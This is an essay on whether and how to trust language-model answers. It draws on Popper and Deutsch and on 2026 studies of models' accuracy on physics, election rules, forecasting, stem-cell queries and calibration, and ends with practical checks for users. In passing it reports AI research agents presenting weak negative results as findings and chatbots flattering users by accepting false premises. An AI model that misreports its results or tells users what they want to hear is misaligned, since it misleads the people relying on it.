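Popper thought that philosophers should stop looking for sources that deserve this kind of trust. In his 1960 lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, he says that there are many sources of knowledge "but none has authority". Suppose someone reads in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is returning to London early, and doubts it. If he tries to trace the report to its origin, he will find an editor who had a telephone call from the Prime Minister's office, and will then have to find the person who took the call and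 ask how that person recognised the caller. Each answer raises new questions. Popper says a sensible reader would instead ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office and ask whether the news is true.

Popper compares the search for authoritative sources to the old political question of who should rule. He prefers to ask how institutions can stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. Similarly, he would replace the question of where knowledge comes from with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" His answer is to criticize guesses, whatever their origin. He also denies that clarity is a mark of truth, although he thinks obscurity may be a sign of error. A reader who followed him would not trust an answer because it was well written.

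On this view, "a chatbot told me" is not a reason to accept or reject a claim. Deutsch is committed to the same rule, because in his essay *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013) he recommends traditions of criticism "directed at the content of ideas, not their sources", in a passage that IdeaFestival quotes. He can therefore deny that models are authorities, but he can't dismiss an answer just because a model wrote it.

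One weakness of Popper's newspaper example is that the friend in the Prime Minister's office is also a source. The reader believes her because she is well placed to know. Popper partly concedes this. He says some papers in the *Physical Review* have "more authority" on a problem in physics than a newspaper article, and that historians have to examine their sources. He even calls tradition, including what people tell us and what we read, by far our most important source of knowledge apart from what is inborn.

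Nobody has time to criticize everything, so people need some way to decide what to check. A follower of Popper could treat "this model is reliable about drug doses" as a conjecture to test, and give it up if it fails. The model's record would then help users decide where to look for errors, though it would not establish that any particular answer is true.

### Textbooks, professors and Deutsch

If no source has authority, the argument about language models applies to people too. A student learns to reproduce his textbooks, picks up the way experts talk, and passes exams by giving the answers his examiners expect. If the textbooks are wrong, he will be wrong too, and his pupils may believe him partly because he sounds like an expert. Doctors, for example, kept up the mistaken belief that stress causes ulcers.

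Deutsch gives his own examples of mistakes that, if he is right, experts passed on for centuries before chatbots existed. *Book Review*, a discussion of *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes him as calling the idea that knowledge needs authority a misconception dating from antiquity, and as saying that most courses in the philosophy of knowledge still teach a version of it. In Nautilus' 2015 interview *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good To Be Wrong*, he says that popular science leads readers to confuse theories with the metaphors used to explain them. In another conversation, *Finding Our Way*, he traces wrong ideas about science to 18th-century empiricism, and thinks it slightly unfair to blame universities.

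The argument also applies to Deutsch. Some readers will accept his opinion of language models because he is a distinguished physicist who writes with assurance. By Goldman's criteria, they should look at his record on this subject, which includes his failed forecast about the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch's own position supports this scrutiny, since he writes in his Nautilus essay that a fallibilist can't claim to be infallible even about fallibilism.

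### Who notices the mistakes

People who trust professors more than models may reply that human experts can notice and correct their own errors, while models can't. Perc lists metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, as one of seven differences between models and people. A professor whose student corrects her can change next year's lecture, but a model that accepts a correction in one conversation may well repeat the mistake in the next, because conversations don't change its parameters. Its developers have to retrain it or add the correction to what it reads, but then every user benefits at once.

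Within a single task, the difference is smaller, since models can already use Lean's error messages to repair a proof. It is harder for them to find a mistake when nothing outside them signals one. To measure this, researchers could ask a model to review its own answers without telling it which were wrong. Suppose that 80% were right, and that the review corrects half of the wrong answers but spoils 5% of the right ones. Accuracy would then rise to

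0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86%

If the review made 15% of the right answers wrong, accuracy would fall to 78%, even though the model would have corrected just as many mistakes. Researchers should give human experts the same test, because people also struggle to doubt what everyone in their field believes.

Popper calls criticizing one's own theories highly desirable "but not indispensable", since other people may do it instead. For example, most doctors who blamed stress for ulcers needed Marshall and Warren to find the mistake.

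This suggests a better reason to trust a good textbook more than a chatbot. Reviewers read the textbook before it is published, thousands of readers see the same page, and the author can correct it in the next edition. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else sees it, so its mistakes can escape the criticism that printed mistakes would eventually get. This reason has nothing to do with understanding, and it no longer applies when people examine a model's work in public, as they did with the Riemann proof.

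### A better record without an explanation

Suppose a model had a better record than any available expert but couldn't produce an explanation of why its answers were right. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a similar thought experiment by Terence Tao. An AI has produced a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, and the treatment has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, but no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking the treatment. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it.

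The critics are right about that patient. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. A good trial is evidence that a treatment works, wherever the idea for it came from.

It is harder to know what to do when there has been no trial. Suppose that a model is right about 95% of tumours and the best specialist about 85%, that their errors are independent, and that they disagree about whether a particular tumour is malignant. One of them must be right, and the probability that it is the model is

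(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 77%

A patient who knew nothing else should go with the model. But the specialist can give reasons, and one of them may show that the model's record doesn't apply. For example, she may know that an old surgical scar can look like a tumour on this kind of scan, and that few of the model's training scans showed such scars. The model gives no reasons for its answer, so the patient can't tell whether it allowed for the scar. Duede (2022) notes that this opacity is particularly concerning in high-stakes settings such as medical diagnosis.

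Deutsch makes a similar point about weather forecasts in *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*. He says we might be almost as satisfied with a complete and perfect forecast as with an explanation. Real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect, so it helps to know what they are based on. He would take more precautions if forecasters attributed tomorrow's expected wind to a distant hurricane than if they attributed it to a nearby area of high pressure.

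Deutsch's theory is less helpful in deciding which unexplained ideas to test. In the same chapter, he considers the claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Nobody has tested it, and he thinks we rightly presume it is false, because it comes with no explanation and there are infinitely many claims like it. Suppose a model recommends the grass, and its last fifty unexplained recommendations all worked. Most doctors would then want a trial, although only the source of the claim has changed. Deutsch could reply that the fifty successes need explaining, and that the best explanation may be that the model contains some knowledge about colds. That would let him take the model's record into account, but he would have to relax his rule that criticism should ignore where an idea came from.

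## How reliable model answers are on different kinds of question

Fifty good answers about cold remedies would be poor evidence that the same model is right about election rules, so users need to know which kinds of question models get wrong. If Deutsch is right that language models imitate expert language rather than discover or verify truth, they should do badly where most of what people have written is false. But developers also train models on tasks that software can grade, which suggests that errors should be most common where answers are hard to check.

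### Four examples

Suppose a borrower asks for the monthly payment on a £200,000 loan over 25 years at 5% interest. Textbooks give the correct formula:

200,000 × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−300), where r = 0.05/12

The monthly payment comes to £1,169.18. She can check it with a spreadsheet that adds each month's interest to the balance and subtracts the payment. If the figure is right, the balance should reach zero after 300 months. The written record is sound on this kind of question, and the answer is easy to check.

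A voter asks a language model for the last day to register. Her state has just moved the deadline from 30 days before the election to 15, but ten old web pages still say 30 and only the state's site says 15. The old pages were correct when they were written and are now wrong. The voter can find the right answer in a minute on the state's site.

A home buyer asks a language model whether the central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The bank's past decisions and the economic figures are well documented, but nobody can check the answer until the bank meets.

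A father asks a language model whether stem cells can help his son's autism. Only clinical trials could settle the question, and many of the web pages about it come from clinics that sell the treatment. The available information is poor, and he has no easy way to check the model's answer.

Under both accounts, a model should answer the loan question correctly and have trouble with the stem cell question. The accounts differ on the voter's question about registration deadlines and the home buyer's question, which calls for a forecast. Models should do worse on deadlines if errors depend on the written record, but worse on forecasts if errors depend on how hard an answer is to check. Nobody can forecast correctly every time, so a fair test would compare models' forecasts with those of skilled people.

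Several studies from 2026 tested AI systems on different kinds of question. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave physics problems to AI agents, which are language models equipped with software tools. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study that included election questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting bots with professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study of chatbot answers about stem cells.

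| Answer | Written record | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Sound | 50 unpublished physics calculations | Best agent got 49 right |
| Cheap to check | Poor | Election questions put to four chatbots | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
| Hard to check | Sound | Forecasts by ten top bots and ten professionals | Statistical tie |
| Hard to check | Sound | Two unpublished AI research questions | Experts rejected both papers |
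| Hard to check | Poor | 540 queries about stem-cell treatments | 23.4% of links led to businesses selling treatments |

These tests measure different things, so the percentages don't show which kind of question is hardest.

### Physics calculations

Physicists working on subjects from fluid flow to cosmology supplied the 50 problems, most of which require adapting a known method to a new case. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. One problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asks for the equivalent result in four. The solver has to find the right equations, change them and then solve them numerically. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, and ran each agent once with web search and once without.

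| Model | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With 50 problems, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Search made little difference, and the researchers conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Astra solved three more problems with search and failed none that it had solved without it. But even if search had no effect, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25).

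Some of the errors look like those of Deutsch's students, who have a feel for the tests but don't understand the mathematics. Gemini and GLM found the five-dimensional calculation and used its formulas in four dimensions, where they don't apply. Opus took its starting values from a relevant paper instead of using those given in the problem, and it made this mistake only when it could search. Deutsch's description therefore fits some agents on some problems, but not Astra, which adapted the methods correctly almost every time.

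The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one each time. A model can be right where a specialist is wrong. But the experts had not published these errors, so Astra could not have learned them, and the result doesn't show that it would avoid repeating a mistake printed in every textbook. The researchers could also easily have missed an error that Astra shared with an expert, because the two answers would have matched. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors a little more likely.

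A physicist who asks a model about a new problem has no known answer to compare with the model's. Checking the whole calculation might take her the day she hoped to save by using the model, so she can check the answer quickly only if she finds a shorter test.

### Election rules

Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots did especially badly on elections, where 90% of their answers fell short on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. In a later review of 3,000 voter guides written by AI, leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%, according to Wilkins (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

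States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains why these questions are difficult. Registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct, and change with every election cycle. A page that was accurate two years ago may now make someone miss a deadline. The errors therefore occur where step 3 of the argument predicts, in a subject where much of the text is wrong for the person asking. But they need not be misconceptions, since the old pages may have been true when they were published.

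Errors about voting rules are easier to prevent than misconceptions, because each state publishes the correct rules on its own website. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's site less than half the time. Retraining a model on better documents would help only until the rules changed. It would be more useful for the software to look up the official page each time and have the model follow it.

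### Forecasts

On Metaculus, professionals and bots forecast the same events, and the site scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

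No document states the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, so the bots can't have copied the answers, but they could have copied other people's forecasts. Whether AI forecasters do this is the main dispute about ForecastBench, another test, which gives forecasters the current prediction-market price on some questions. When a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens sells for 70 cents, traders think the event is about 70% likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, replies that none of the forecasters with enough results to judge had reliably beaten the price, and that 442 had done worse than they would have by simply repeating it.

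The superforecasters' combined forecast didn't reliably beat the market price either, so this is no reason to prefer people, but it does show that a forecaster can score well without having discovered anything. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that follows the market will follow its overreactions. It describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts when news caused a swing in expectations about the US Federal Reserve, and who were right. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and its claim that Metaculus professionals have always led by a large margin no longer fits the 2026 results.

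AI did better on forecasts, judged against skilled people, than on election facts that anyone could look up. This suggests that the written record explains where errors fall better than ease of checking does. But the comparison is rough, because Forum AI tested ordinary chatbots in the spring and Metaculus tested the best of many bots built for forecasting. A fairer test would put both kinds of question to one model with the same tools.

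### Stem cells

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" from five cities. The answers contained 5,025 links, of which nearly 1,200 led to businesses selling treatments. That share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. All six had the same internet to draw on, so the large differences probably come at least partly from how developers built the systems.

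Snyder's team counted links rather than mistakes, so a chatbot that linked to a clinic may still have warned that its treatment was unproven. But many of the stem-cell businesses made claims they could not support, and the team notes in the published study that clinics like these use the language of scientific research to look legitimate. A model that judges pages by how expert they sound would have trouble telling a clinic's advertisement from a hospital's advice.

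About 17% of the commercial links (200) led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers think these clinics published pages about stem cells only to attract people searching for that topic. A chatbot with web search can pick up such a page the day it appears, without new training. Search therefore helps the voter, whose state runs a reliable site, more than it helps the father.

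### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified results and what it can do on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote.

In that study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. The paper's authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as findings. They stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. On a six-point scale, one of the agents' papers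 scored 2 and the other scored 1. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

These results suggest that a sound written record is not enough to make a model's answers reliable. The agents could draw on the published research, and they proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but no software could check whether an experiment was worth running. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from physics, that agents lack taste in choosing problems and rarely switch to an easier but equally interesting one. They say they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

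However, two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches, which they may have preferred. A larger problem is that showing a "growing" gap requires measuring open-ended work on at least two dates, and Kirgis and colleagues measured it once. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Until they do, a difference between Opus 4.8's research and GPT-6 Astra's physics could be due to the kind of task or to Astra being the newer model.

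Forecasting is the best evidence against a widening gap. Forecasters have to decide what matters and weigh conflicting reports, and they can't check their answers at the time, yet bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that in 2025 he thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind and thinks they reason through a question much as a skilled forecaster does, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that developers can test their bots on past questions because every forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but that an interpretation of Mill can never be tested this way. The gap they describe may therefore apply mainly to work that has no definite right answer, rather than to all work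 that is hard to check.

### Whether models know which answers are doubtful

If models estimated their own confidence accurately, users could check only the doubtful answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions involved imagining physical scenes, doing precise arithmetic, recalling particular words from well-known books, and stating facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

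The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guesses and honestly says 25% averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about what a model would get if it always claimed to be 90% sure and was right 55% of the time.

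Five models scored worse than an honest guesser would, but this doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

which is also worse than 0.1875. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy is more direct. By that measure Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenes and words from books.

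Stated confidence is thus a useful guide with some models and a bad one with others, and a user can't tell from a single answer which kind of model they are using. None of the four kinds of question was about widespread misconceptions. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes another approach to measuring uncertainty, a method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that estimates how uncertainty in a network's parameters affects some of its predictions. Nobody has yet shown that this method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

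### What a user can check

Each of the following checks catches a different kind of mistake, and most take only a few minutes.

Opening the cited source catches invented references and claims that the source doesn't support. The States United Democracy Center mentions a study commissioned by *The New York Times* in which Google's AI summaries often made claims that their sources didn't support. It also helps to check the date and who runs the site. The voter would see from the date that a deadline was old. Snyder advises people to consider the motives of whoever is behind a link, and the father would then see that a page about stem cells belongs to a clinic selling them. This check fails when a reputable source is mistaken.

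To find out whether an answer is disputed, a user can ask for the strongest rival account, the best criticisms of each and the evidence that would decide between them. A teacher who asks this about learning styles should hear about the experiments that failed to support them. Models can criticise work well even when their own is poor. Agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had other AI systems review their drafts, and over dozens of rounds the reviews raised many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, where a human researcher might have started again. But a model can also argue well for a bad rival, so the teacher should look for a criticism she can follow up rather than count the arguments on each side. The model may also fail to criticise a misconception that nobody has criticised in print.

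Putting the question from the opposite assumption catches flattery. The teacher could ask why matching lessons to learning styles helps pupils and then, in a new conversation, why it doesn't. Suppose a model challenges a false assumption 40% of the time and a true one 10% of the time, and that the claim starts with even odds. If she asks only the first question and the model goes along with it, the probability that learning styles help rises to

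0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If she asks both, and the model accepts the first assumption but challenges the second, it rises to

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

If the model accepts both assumptions, the probability stays at 50%, and she has learned that its agreement was not evidence. The calculation assumes the two replies are independent. If the model has a consistent misconception, it will give the same wrong answer in both conversations, and the check will make her more confident in the mistake.

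Asking a second model has the same weakness, because models often share their errors. Adding more models can even make the answer worse. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots did. A second model is more useful if the user asks it to find a fault in the first answer or to test that answer in a different way.

The best protection against a shared error is to check a consequence of the answer, because the result doesn't depend on what people have written. If summer happened because the Earth was closer to the sun, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time. Someone in London can rule this out by calling a friend in Sydney in July, when it is winter there. For a calculation, the physicist can test the method on a simple case whose answer she already knows.

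Engineers who build computer simulations distinguish verification, checking that they solved the equations correctly, from validation, checking that they used the right equations. An agent that uses a five-dimensional formula in four dimensions may do all the arithmetic correctly, so rerunning its program would not reveal the mistake. Engineers also vary the inputs to see which ones matter. According to Highfield, Coveney's team counted 940 inputs to a simulation that influenced British policy on COVID-19, and found that three of them accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. The borrower can do the same by varying the interest rate on her loan. At 6% the payment would be £1,288.60, about £119 more, so she should confirm the rate before checking the payment to the penny.

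The father can't safely test the chatbot's answer at home. He can ask it for controlled trials of stem cells in autistic children, open them and take them to his son's doctor. If the trials don't settle the question, asking the chatbot again won't either.
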